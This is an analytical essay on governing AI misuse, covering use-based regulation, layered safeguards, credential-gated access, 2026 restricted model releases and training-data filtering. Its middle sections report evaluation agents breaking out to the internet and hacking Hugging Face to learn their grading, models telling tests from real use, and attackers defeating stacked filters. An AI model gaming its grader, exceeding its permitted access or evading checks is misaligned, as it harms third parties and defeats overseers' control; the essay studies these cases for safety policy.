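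*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) compares AI models with pens and computers. Howard argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose device will never cause harm, and that governments do not ask paper-makers to ensure that people write only nice things. In a 2024 passage on Simon Willison's Weblog, he extends the comparison to web browsers, calculators and word processors. If governments insist on a guarantee, developers can provide it only by keeping the model private and offering the public a narrow service, such as a chatbot. The companies' staff would still have the full model, and if AI becomes extremely powerful, that would give them an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the governments that are supposed to regulate them.

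Howard expects this arrangement to be unstable. A thief can copy a model's parameters, and any large company or government willing to spend about $100 million (his 2023 estimate) could train its own. Thousands of people could also pool the graphics chips in their gaming computers, so a government would have to monitor personal computers to prevent unauthorised training. He therefore thinks restrictions would not stop the most determined people but would keep AI from those who might use it to protect others.

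He would regulate uses instead, especially in areas such as medicine, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. Anyone connecting an AI system to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose the connection, and some connections would need safety checks first. If machines that print DNA could help somebody make a dangerous germ, he would secure those machines. Securing them would be a big job, but smaller and less intrusive than restricting all the world's computers.

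Howard is right that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose tool will be harmless, and his concern about power is serious. But the comparison with pens is hard to reconcile with that concern. A company that owned all the pens would have some advantage but would not become more powerful than any state. If AI could make its owners that powerful, it could presumably also make a malicious user much more dangerous than a pen could. Howard's answer is that most people are good and would use the same models for protection. That may work where many defenders can share a solution, as in computer security, but it is less reassuring where one attacker can do irreversible harm before anyone responds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), objects that no law can let everyone publish any open-weight model they like and also deal with catastrophic risks.

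### From tools to agents

Narayanan and Kapoor share Howard's concern about concentrated power. The main policy in their 2025 essay is resilience, which means improving society's ability to cope with harm rather than keeping AI in a few hands. They also stress that defenders need capable models. Google, for example, has added language models to its tools for finding flaws in open-source software. Making other models useless for finding flaws would not stop determined attackers, who could train their own. They still see some value in training models to refuse, since it reduces harmful or biased answers and makes misuse harder for casual wrongdoers.

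In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks the dangers of AI justify extraordinary government restrictions. They expect AI to change the economy slowly because organisations take a long time to adopt new technology, but they acknowledge that an attacker does not have to wait for that adoption. Their confidence about misuse depends instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and on whether society builds its defences. They concede that governments have been reluctant to invest in these defences, and warn that without such investment policymakers may be forced into restrictions that are more burdensome and less effective.

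In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe how hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. No malicious user had asked for this, so it was not misuse in the usual sense. Howard argued in 2023 that models "don't do anything themselves" and that developing one therefore cannot be harmful. He could reply that somebody had connected these agents to tools, which counts as use. But the people using them were developers running a test, so regulating only the use of finished products would have missed the danger.

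Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that downstream defences would also help against AI that acts against its users' intentions. This seems right, since a secure website is harder to break into whether the intruder is a criminal or an AI agent trying to get a better grade. However, such incidents also give developers a reason to change the agents themselves, because the harmful plan came from the agent and was not hidden in a criminal's separate program.

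### Ordinary outputs and dangerous ones

The argument is strongest when good and bad users want the same thing, as with emails and much of computer security. In 2026, the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, argued that an export control on advanced AI would hurt defenders more than attackers. It cited the security expert Katie Moussouris, who had read the research behind the measure and thought the model had only found flaws, fixed them and tested the result, as defenders do every day.

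The argument is much weaker for outputs that are harmful in almost any context. Making a sexual image of a child is itself wrong, so no later filter can fully prevent the harm. Complete instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands are a less clear-cut case, because a few researchers might have a legitimate reason to want them. But very few people would lose anything if a model refused, so the total benefit lost in the earlier formula is small, while *H* is enormous because one attacker's success could be a catastrophe.

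Narayanan and Kapoor reply that someone planning a biological attack would mostly ask about ordinary biology, so a developer who wanted to be certain of giving no help would have to block the whole subject. They also noted in 2024 that the basic information was already online and that the laboratory work was the hard part. These are good reasons not to rely on refusals alone. But certainty is a very high standard, and Baker and Haddon did not demand it of airbags. A model that explains general biology but refuses the most dangerous specific requests may make an attacker do more work, and some attackers will fail. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), therefore recommends putting some safeguards in the model and others around it.

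Downstream defence also requires something that can stop an attack before it does harm. A phishing email has to get past a filter, a browser and a suspicious reader, whereas a bullet arrives in a fraction of a second and meets fewer obstacles, perhaps a locked door or body armour. Apart from deciding who may have a gun, people who think that gun safety lies in the use therefore have far fewer defences to rely on than Narayanan and Kapoor do.

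## The case for several layers, and the case for keeping the thing out of reach

Most attacks that use AI, unlike a bullet, have to get past several obstacles before they hurt anyone. Many AI safety researchers therefore want protection in the model, around it and in the outside world, so that no single safeguard has to be perfect. Others agree that design alone is not enough, but think some systems are too dangerous even with several safeguards. They would restrict these systems to very few people or not build them at all. Governments similarly restrict access to nuclear weapons, which they fit with locks but also keep under guard.

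### Choosing where to put a safeguard

Cullen O'Keefe thought that the 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology made some important points and some mistakes. In his view, the best place for a safeguard is sometimes the model, sometimes the system around it and sometimes the setting in which people use it. Finding the right place takes skill, and a blanket rule that excludes any of them is unhelpful. This changes the question from whether models can be safe to where each harm is easiest to stop. Phishing may be easiest to stop at the email filter, while sexual images of children are easiest to stop at the model.

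Engineers have long experience of choosing between such places. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call the traditional approach downstream safety, because engineers assess a system where people will use it. A humanoid robot needs different safeguards in a care home, where it may bump into frail people, and in a factory, where the people most at risk are probably the maintenance staff. Engineers start with a hazard, such as a pump that delivers the wrong dose, and work back to the faults that could cause it. They also work forwards from each part's possible failures. They then try to design the system so that no single failure can cause the hazard.

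AI companies mostly practise what McDermid and colleagues call upstream safety. They test what a model can do in general, hire people to attack it, and retrain it or add filters. The results can look alarming to a traditional engineer, who may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million operations. In some published tests of AI models, attackers got past the safeguards in tens of per cent of attempts. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after an attack succeeds, which upstream tests largely leave out.

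Each approach could supply what the other lacks. Someone using a language model to plan ships' voyages, for example, needs to know how the model tends to fail, and the AI company could learn from downstream engineers how to combine safeguards. But it is hard to assess a part without knowing where it will go, and a general-purpose model has far more possible uses than an electric motor. One of the three researchers had advised on a motor that might drive a single wheel or a whole axle, and even this small amount of variety made the analysis harder than assessing one actual design.

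McDermid and colleagues especially want AI companies to look for common failures, in which several protections fail together. A flood can disable a pump and its backup, and two computers running the same software can make the same mistake at the same time. Some researchers have proposed trusting an AI adviser to judge whether another AI system is safe. McDermid and colleagues find this highly questionable, partly because two models trained on the same data are likely to have similar weaknesses.

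### Three barriers and one way past them

Suppose a company puts three barriers between attackers and a dangerous answer. It trains the model to refuse, uses one program to screen the model's answers, and uses another to look for suspicious conversations. Suppose also that each barrier stops 90 per cent of attempts. If the barriers fail independently, an attempt gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. The main attraction of layers is that three mediocre barriers can together stop as many attempts as one that is nearly perfect.

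Suppose that some attempts use a method that defeats all three barriers. This is plausible, because all three may be language models that read the same text. Let *s* be the share of attempts that use this method, and let *q* be the chance that any other attempt gets past a particular barrier. The company tests each barrier separately and still finds that 10 per cent of attempts get through, so *s* + (1 − *s*)*q* = 0.1. The share of attempts that get past all three is *s* + (1 − *s*)*q*³.

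| Attempts that use the shared method | Attempts each barrier stops in a separate test | Attempts that get past all three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | about 11 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 20 | 90% | about 50 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 100 in 1,000 |

In the bottom row, the protection is a hundred times worse than in the top row, and two of the three barriers add nothing. Testing each barrier separately gives the same result in every row, so a company can discover the problem only by attacking all the barriers together.

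Adding a poor barrier of a different kind can help more than adding a good one of the same kind, because barriers that share a weakness can never reduce the share of attempts that succeed below *s*. If one attempt in 100 uses the shared method, a fourth barrier with the same weakness reduces the successes only from about 10.7 in 1,000 to about 10.1. If the attacker instead also needed laboratory materials, and suppliers who check their customers turned away half of the attackers, the successes would fall to about 5.4 in 1,000.

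Attackers can also try again. Even if each attempt has only a one in 1,000 chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A company can reduce this risk by closing an account after a few suspicious requests, as long as the attacker cannot easily open another.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines "defence-in-depth" as layers of independent safeguards, so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm. It compares this to controlling infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing are all imperfect but together reduce infections substantially. For AI, the layers it describes include safety training, filters on the model's inputs and outputs, further monitoring, and protections outside the AI system, such as controls on the materials needed for a biological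 attack. Bengio and colleagues expect the approach to help with accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, but less with effects spread across a whole society.

The evidence they collected is mixed. Developers reported that attacks with hidden instructions succeeded less often against newer models, but attackers given ten attempts still succeeded relatively often. Another project gathered more than 60,000 attacks that made leading models break their companies' rules. There was little evidence about how well safeguards work across real uses, partly because companies differ widely in how much they disclose. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which row of the table best fits any particular company. The answer is clearer for an open-weight model, because someone who runs it privately avoids the company's filters and monitoring at once.

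### Credentials for dangerous answers

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on the fact that people can hide their intentions from a model. A user can claim to be a nurse, and the model has only the user's word for it. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes checking such claims outside the conversation. The system would work as follows:

1. The company and outside experts sort sensitive subjects into categories by field and risk. In Wybitul's example from the biology of disease, basic knowledge is low-risk, gene-editing protocols are moderate-risk, and the surface proteins of viruses are high-risk.
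2. The company chooses a credential for each category. Low-risk answers need none, moderate-risk answers need proof of identity, and high-risk answers need a biosafety certificate.
3. While the model is producing an answer, a classifier checks whether the answer belongs to a restricted category.
4. The system compares that category with the credentials it has on record for the user.
5. If they match, the user gets the answer. If they don't, the system refuses and explains which credential is missing. When the classifier is unsure, the system can keep a fuller record and review the answer before releasing it.

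The system is meant to stop attackers who split a forbidden question into several ordinary-looking ones. Current safeguards tend to let the smaller questions through, because refusing them would frustrate too many students and scientists. Wybitul would refuse them by default and answer them for people with the right credential.

Credentials improve the trade-off in the earlier formula for refusing a whole category, because they divide its users into a safer group and a riskier one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten of 1,000 requests are harmful. People with credentials send 900 of the 990 legitimate requests but only one of the harmful ones. If stopping a harmful request does as much good as answering 50 legitimate ones, a company that cannot check credentials should answer everybody. A company that can check them should refuse people who lack them, which stops nine harmful requests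 but also blocks 90 legitimate ones. If stopping a harmful request does as much good as answering 200 legitimate ones, a company that cannot check credentials should refuse everybody. A company that can check them can answer 900 of the legitimate requests and still stop nine of the ten harmful ones.

Requiring credentials might cause little inconvenience. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system requiring them for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of requests, while one existing set of filters wrongly refuses about 0.5 per cent. Existing services can check somebody's identity for less than two dollars. A company could also begin by requiring credentials only for answers it now refuses to everyone, so legitimate users would lose nothing.

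Building a reliable classifier is difficult. The most robust alternative would be to train a separate model for each group of users, leaving out the knowledge that group isn't allowed to access, but a company might then have to maintain dozens of models. Wybitul suggests storing each kind of restricted knowledge in its own small module inside one model. The system would detect when a module was active, and an attacker who kept it inactive would also lose access to the knowledge. Nobody had tested this idea when Wybitul proposed it. Ordinary filters are available now, but they are sometimes less capable than the model they monitor, and attackers can exploit the difference.

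The title of Wybitul's paper is an overstatement. A biosafety certificate is evidence of who somebody is and what training they have, but not of what they intend to do. Credentials therefore turn part of the misuse problem into one of unauthorised use, which is easier to handle, but a qualified scientist who wants to hurt people would still pass the check, and someone who steals that scientist's account might too. The system would not help much with phishing either, because no company would ask for a certificate before letting its AI write an email. Wybitul also acknowledges that linking people's identities to their questions risks surveillance, and that some countries may have no suitable certificate for researchers.

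### Harm before the product is finished

Proposals for layers and credentials assume that a company has a finished model and must decide how to offer it. Korzekwa (2023), who wrote for the research group AI Impacts, criticises that assumption in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*. Under the usual approach to product safety, a company develops something, tests it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. This approach suits a car with a faulty brake line, which endangers the public only when it reaches the road, but Korzekwa gives two reasons why it does not suit advanced AI.

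Tests of a finished system are not a reliable guide to how it will behave afterwards. In an experiment with simulated evolution, a researcher put each mutant organism in a separate test environment and deleted any that reproduced too quickly. The organisms evolved to stop reproducing in that environment, so they survived the test and then multiplied outside it. A simulated robot hand being trained to grasp an object learned to move between the object and the camera, which made it look as if it were grasping. These are simple systems, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for AI models to distinguish tests from real use.

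Korzekwa's other reason is that an AI system can do harm during development. This was mostly a prediction in 2023, but the break-in at Hugging Face happened during an evaluation. According to Fortune (2026), the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident as a reason to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training.

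Korzekwa also warns that AI may become very dangerous before anyone understands it well. That would be a problem because product safety depends heavily on learning from failure. Chemical engineers learned a great deal from the Flixborough explosion because it left the rest of the industry intact. A large enough AI disaster might leave nobody able to apply the lesson. Smaller failures can still be useful, and OpenAI worked on isolating its test environments better after the Hugging Face incident, but nobody can guarantee that the small failures will come first. Korzekwa accepts that product-style rules may help in combination with others, but does not propose an alternative.

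### The doomed climber

Safety measures might even make the eventual disaster worse. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher first. A fall from four feet might break a few bones, and a fall from higher up might kill her, so it is kinder to refuse.

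They think AI may be in the same position, and set out the argument roughly like this:

1. At some point, AI will cause a serious failure, such as an event that kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure, so AI can be expected to be more powerful when it comes.
4. People should not do things that they expect to make matters worse.
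5. They should therefore not provide the safety measures.

The three philosophers present this as a puzzle and find the conclusion surprising and rather disturbing. It does not apply to most ordinary safety measures. Sterilising a scalpel, for instance, does not lead to more dangerous scalpels.

Suppose that a failure this year would do one unit of damage and that this damage grows by 20 per cent a year. If the chance of failure in each year is *p*, the expected damage from the first failure is *p*/(1 − 1.2(1 − *p*)), provided that *p* is more than one-sixth. Halving the annual chance of failure from 50 to 25 per cent therefore doubles the expected damage, from 1.25 units to 2.5.

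The result depends on the assumption that failure must come eventually. The danger might instead last only five years, if developers then find a reliable way to control AI or stop making it more powerful. In that case, the expected damage is about 1.15 units with an annual risk of 50 per cent, 1.02 with 25 per cent and 0.33 with 5 per cent. Safety measures help here because they may prevent a failure until the danger has passed.

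Cappelen and colleagues doubt this kind of optimism. Safety measures depend on fallible people, and each step closer to perfection is harder than the last, whereas causing damage doesn't require near-perfection. Using AI to improve safety may not solve the problem, because even a brief period in which the dangers outpace the defences could be enough for a catastrophe. These points make a long run without any failure seem unlikely, but they don't show that failure is certain. A safeguard also doesn't have to work forever if the most dangerous period is short.

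Another reply is to use downstream defences, which soften the fall as a net would. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary measures such as antiviral drugs, and they accept that handles fixed to the rock could be an excellent idea, since the climber can grab them on the way up or down. But they doubt that anything comparable would work against the worst disasters, because some harm, such as death, is irreversible.

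A third reply is that the argument puts too much weight on the first failure. In an example from Cappelen and colleagues, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack much larger, but is obviously right because it saves 2,000 lives. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but answer that real disasters are less predictable and that the loss of the village might have warned the town. That is possible, but the case against safety measures then depends on a guess about how people would react to a disaster, which seems a weak reason to let 2,000 people die.

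The argument is more convincing as a warning about safeguards that encourage developers to build more powerful systems. Even then, withholding the safeguards is an odd remedy when someone could try to persuade developers not to build those systems. Cappelen and colleagues themselves mention bans on some kinds of AI research as a possible consequence of their view.

### Powerful tools without autonomy

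Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would stop AI development at a particular level of capability. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence by three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling a wide range of tasks) and intelligence (doing them well). Aguirre thinks the main danger comes from combining all three at or above the level of the best humans. A system that lacks one of them can still be very useful, such as one that is brilliant at a single kind of task, or one that can do many tasks but works under constant human supervision. Aguirre calls such systems Tool AI and expects them to deliver most of what people want from the technology, including medical and scientific advances.

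Aguirre does not think better training would make a system with the full combination safe. Even if the system reliably did what its owners wanted, a few companies could use it to replace much of the world's workforce and gain enormous power. Governments might go to war to prevent a rival from getting it first. If the system did not do what its owners wanted, he thinks people would be unable to control it because it would be faster and more capable than they are.

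Aguirre proposes several measures to keep the combination from being built. Developers would have to report how much computing power they use, and governments would cap the amount for both training and running a model. The law would enforce the caps, as would security features in the chips. Developers of systems with all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Makers of more limited systems could be exempt. The most dangerous systems would need extensive guarantees before development began. He considers the plan practical because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. He would allow more autonomous systems later, once humanity knows how to build them safely.

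This is a serious answer to Korzekwa's problem, since it applies before a system exists. But computing power is a crude measure of danger, and governments would have to keep lowering the cap as developers learned to build equally capable systems with less of it. Tool AI could also be misused. A narrow system for designing proteins may have no autonomy and still be useful to someone planning a biological attack. Aguirre accepts that tools would need careful management, but thinks societies can govern those risks as they do the risks of other powerful technologies.

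Companies have moved in the opposite direction. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) described a forthcoming model, Astra, that could discover new weaknesses in many well-defended computer systems and work out how to attack them. With suitable tools and access, it could do this without a human directing it. OpenAI responded by strengthening its safeguards and limiting who could use the most dangerous abilities.

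### Vetted customers in 2026

Anthropic had already restricted a whole model in April, when it gave its most capable one to a consortium called Project Glasswing but not to the public, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reported. The members included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, along with more than 40 other organisations, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The purpose was to give defenders a head start. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) said that companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software would get access first, so that they could strengthen their code and share what they learned.

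OpenAI relied more on checking individual users. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) argued that its latest coding model could greatly strengthen computer security but also introduced new risks. Under the scheme, people who verified their identity would meet fewer obstacles when doing security work. In April, OpenAI added more tiers, and the highest gave approved defenders a specially trained model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets access.

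In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models. Partly because safeguards were getting in defenders' way, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol. It had just announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company also warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

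Anthropic later combined layers of protection with restricted access. Its public model, Claude Fable 5.2, and its restricted one, Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas, while vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that people could misuse the model's abilities in these areas for cyberattacks or weapons. By default, the company keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse, which adds a layer of protection against customers who pass the vetting. Legitimate users outside the restricted fields may lose little by using Fable. On one test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 75.3, and Anthropic attributes the gap to Fable's safeguards.

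This is also an example of what worries Cappelen and colleagues, because the safeguards allowed Anthropic to offer a more powerful model to the public. But the company had already built the model, so leaving out the safeguards would not have made it less powerful. Without them, Anthropic would have had to either keep the model from the public or release it unprotected.

These releases are much closer to Wybitul's proposal than to Aguirre's. The companies restricted who could use certain abilities but still developed those abilities, and vetting customers does not prevent an accident during testing. The restrictions may also be temporary. AWS described Mythos Preview as the sign of a coming wave of models with similar abilities, and Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations before it released Mythos 5. How much the head start helps defenders depends on how quickly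 they can repair their software, and on whether attackers can meanwhile turn to another company's less protected model.

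## Can the harmful function be removed and the useful one kept?

AI companies would need to vet their customers less if they could remove a model's dangerous abilities and sell the rest to everyone. People have tried to remove the harmful function from several physical products and keep the useful one, with very different results.

### Reactor fuel

Many of the research reactors that the United States and the Soviet Union exported during the Cold War ran on highly enriched uranium. This is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, the kind that splits easily, compared with 0.7 per cent for natural uranium. Some of the fuel was about 90 per cent uranium-235, the level bomb designers prefer. Universities and research institutes, some of them lightly guarded, therefore held material that a thief could have used in a weapon.

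A bomb needs uranium-235 in high concentration, while a reactor needs enough of it to sustain a chain reaction but usually works at a much lower concentration. From 1978, American engineers developed denser fuels that fit roughly the same amount of uranium-235 into the same core, along with much more uranium-238. More than 100 reactors and isotope plants worldwide have since converted to low-enriched uranium or closed, and more than 30 countries have given up all their highly enriched uranium.

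The burden on legitimate users has mostly been small. Scientists typically lose a few per cent of the neutrons they need for experiments. In 2009, a committee of the US National Academies estimated that producing medical isotopes without highly enriched uranium would raise costs by less than 10 per cent. The exceptions are a few very compact and powerful reactors, which need an even denser fuel that has taken decades to develop.

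The evidence of benefit is unusually direct because it doesn't depend on predicting how thieves will behave. They can't steal bomb material from a building that no longer has any. Low-enriched fuel is still radioactive, and a country with an enrichment plant could enrich it further, but thieves lack the equipment to do so.

### Knives without points

Killers in England and Wales use kitchen knives more often than any other kind of blade. In laboratory tests at the University of Leicester, the tip largely determined how easily a kitchen knife penetrated. Rounding the tip therefore makes stabbing harder, while leaving the edge needed to slice food. Someone can still slash with a round-tipped knife, but a slash is less likely than a stab to reach a vital organ.

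Cooks use the point of a knife for some jobs, such as piercing and boning. In 2005, three British emergency doctors asked ten chefs about long pointed knives, and none thought them essential, because a short pointed blade did those jobs just as well. A household could therefore keep a large round-tipped knife and a small pointed one, though this would be somewhat less convenient.

The idea got new attention in 2025. In January, the actor Idris Elba suggested in a BBC documentary that kitchen knives could have blunt ends. Later that year Leanne Lucas, who survived the 2024 stabbings at a children's dance class in Southport, started the Let's Be Blunt campaign to persuade households to switch to blunt-tipped knives. Nottinghamshire Police had already tried giving them to some victims of domestic abuse. National policy focused on blades that few cooks own, such as ninja swords, which became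 illegal in August 2025.

The evidence for these knives comes mainly from laboratory tests. The police scheme is too small to show whether they reduce serious injuries, and millions of pointed knives are already in people's kitchens. But the round tip is a promising design, because it makes a knife much less effective for stabbing while leaving it almost as useful for cooking.

### Bacteria that cannot live outdoors

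In the early 1970s, biologists learned to move genes between species, and some feared that a modified gut bacterium might escape and spread disease. About 140 scientists and others met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to agree on precautions. One of their main proposals was biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

The geneticist Roy Curtiss and his colleagues in Alabama produced the best-known strain, chi 1776. It needed nutrients that it was unlikely to find outside a laboratory, and bile or sunlight readily killed it. The US National Institutes of Health required that no more than one cell in 100 million survive in a natural environment, and it approved the strain in 1976. The work took far longer than some people at Asilomar had expected, partly because early versions survived in unforeseen ways.

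The bacteria used in an experiment have to copy genes, but they don't have to survive in a sewer. In practice, though, the two abilities were not completely separate. Chi 1776 grew slowly, and traces of detergent on glassware could kill it. Researchers did useful work with it, including an early experiment in which bacteria made a precursor of insulin, but many found it exasperating. The authorities relaxed the rules from the late 1970s, as evidence grew that the ordinary laboratory strain also survived poorly in the human gut, and most researchers went back to sturdier bacteria.

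No epidemic followed, but that is poor evidence that the weakening worked, because the original danger was probably much smaller than people had feared. Laboratory tests of survival are better evidence. In 2015, biologists reported bacteria that depended on an artificial nutrient. They found no survivors without it, in tests that could have detected about two in a trillion. However, weakened bacteria protect only against accidents, because a scientist who wanted to cause an epidemic would choose a different organism.

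### Fertiliser

Ammonium nitrate is a fertilizer that bombers have also used in many large attacks, including the one that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995. It is a much harder case than reactor fuel because the same ingredient nourishes crops and is used in the bomb. Manufacturers can't leave it out, so they can only dilute it or combine it with something that makes it harder to use in a bomb.

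Attempts to make ammonium nitrate fertiliser unusable in bombs have had disappointing results. Farmers in Northern Ireland had to switch to a diluted product in the 1970s, but the IRA learned to make bombs from that too. Afghanistan banned ammonium nitrate fertiliser in 2010, but insurgents kept using a diluted version smuggled from Pakistan. An American inventor patented a supposedly non-explosive formula in 1968, but tests after the Oklahoma City bombing showed that it could still explode. In 1998, a US National Research Council committee knew of no additive that, in practical amounts, would stop the fertiliser from exploding.

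Later products may be better. In 2008, Honeywell announced a fertiliser that it said was much harder to turn into an explosive. It contains 26 per cent nitrogen, compared with about 34 per cent in ordinary ammonium nitrate, so farmers have to spread about 30 per cent more of it to supply the same amount of nitrogen (though it also supplies sulphur, which some soils need). In 2013, Sandia National Laboratories offered manufacturers another formula for free. The evidence for such products comes from explosives tests, and the history of the 1968 patent is a reason to be wary of those tests. Reformulation can probably make bombs harder to build, but it has not produced a fertiliser that is clearly useless for making them and works as well for farmers.

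### Leaving things out of what a model reads

Data filtering gives AI developers an option that fertiliser companies lack. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to produce language models that knew little about the biology most relevant to weapons but were otherwise normal. Their method worked as follows:

1. They took about 24,000 scientific documents on worrying topics, which other researchers had collected, and had a language model extract a list of telltale terms.
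2. A simple program searched every training document for these terms. More than 90 per cent of the documents passed, and nobody looked at them again.
3. A small classifier, which had learned from examples of hazardous biology, ordinary biology and general text, scored the documents that contained two or more of the terms.
4. The researchers discarded documents that scored above a threshold and made up the difference with other text.
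5. They trained models from scratch on the result and compared them with a model trained on everything.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8 per cent of the main training set. A milder version used the classifier in the last phase of training, where it kept nearly half of the documents that the word list alone would have removed. The full procedure added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

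The standard multiple-choice test of this kind of biology, WMDP-Bio, can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that models could answer from the options alone, and made another version in which the model judges each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did not appear to lose any ability in other subjects, common sense or reading comprehension.

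The models' ignorance was also fairly durable. O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, and the models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with earlier safeguards. Retraining on unrelated text restored none of the knowledge, though it quickly wore away a rival safeguard. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing for such an attack costs only about $50 for someone who already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think finding the text may be the main obstacle, since the documents and questions behind the WMDP tests cost more than $200,000 to produce.

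A more basic limit is that a filtered model can still use hazardous material if somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for non-experts alone but trivial with the summary of a particular research paper. The filtered models did well when given the summary. A further safeguard, which scrambles how a model processes harmful subjects, prevented this, but no combination of safeguards they tried withstood both retraining and supplied material. They point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it without a model's help. That is true of a single fact, but it is less reassuring if the model can combine twenty papers that the reader couldn't understand, and filtering doesn't remove that skill.

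Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. When other researchers removed abusive text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on knowledge because a precise scientific fact may appear in only a few documents, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without knowing anything in particular.

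### How much goes with it

A filter can do harm by removing too much. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98 per cent of hazardous documents at one setting, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flags are hazardous. At that setting, more than half of the discarded documents would be harmless, and much of that material is probably ordinary biology.

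It helps to filter out individual tokens instead of whole documents, as Rathi and Radford (2026) found in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, a demanding test because the two subjects overlap so much. With token filtering, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) learned medicine only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on medical exams and slightly worse than an unfiltered model in biology, with no noticeable loss elsewhere.

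The filter became more effective as the models grew, but Rathi and Radford call filtering "a blunt instrument" because it removes text about a subject when the developer wants to remove an ability. They warn that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. They also think filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information.

Maiwald and colleagues found a similar pattern in protein language models, which learn from the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins. Biologists use these models to predict things such as how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers often release the parameters, and someone might misuse such a model to help design a dangerous virus. The researchers trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. As the models grew, those trained without viral proteins improved 99 per cent as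 much as the others at predicting the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins, but only 36 per cent as much for viral proteins.

The separation is less clean than it looks. Most of the loss was in one family, the retroviruses, on which the unfiltered model had been best, and for some other families the filter made almost no difference to predictions about mutations. Retraining on the missing sequences, most of which are public, restored average performance for less than $80. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also have to control access to the models or the data. A filtered model would suit somebody designing an industrial enzyme, but it would be a poor tool for a vaccine researcher, who needs to know about viruses for the same reason as an attacker.

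### Parts that come out

Several groups have tested something close to the module Wybitul proposed. They try to collect the hazardous knowledge in one part of a network, so that the developer can remove that part for most customers.

Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia and reserved a small part of the model for biology. Articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved part. On some of the other articles, they switched that part off so that the rest of the model learned to work without it. After training, they set the reserved part to zero. The resulting model knew less biology than one trained without the biology articles. It also knew less biology than one trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science, but it knew more about the last three subjects than that model did. The method needed about 5 or 6 per cent more computing to reach the same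 general knowledge.

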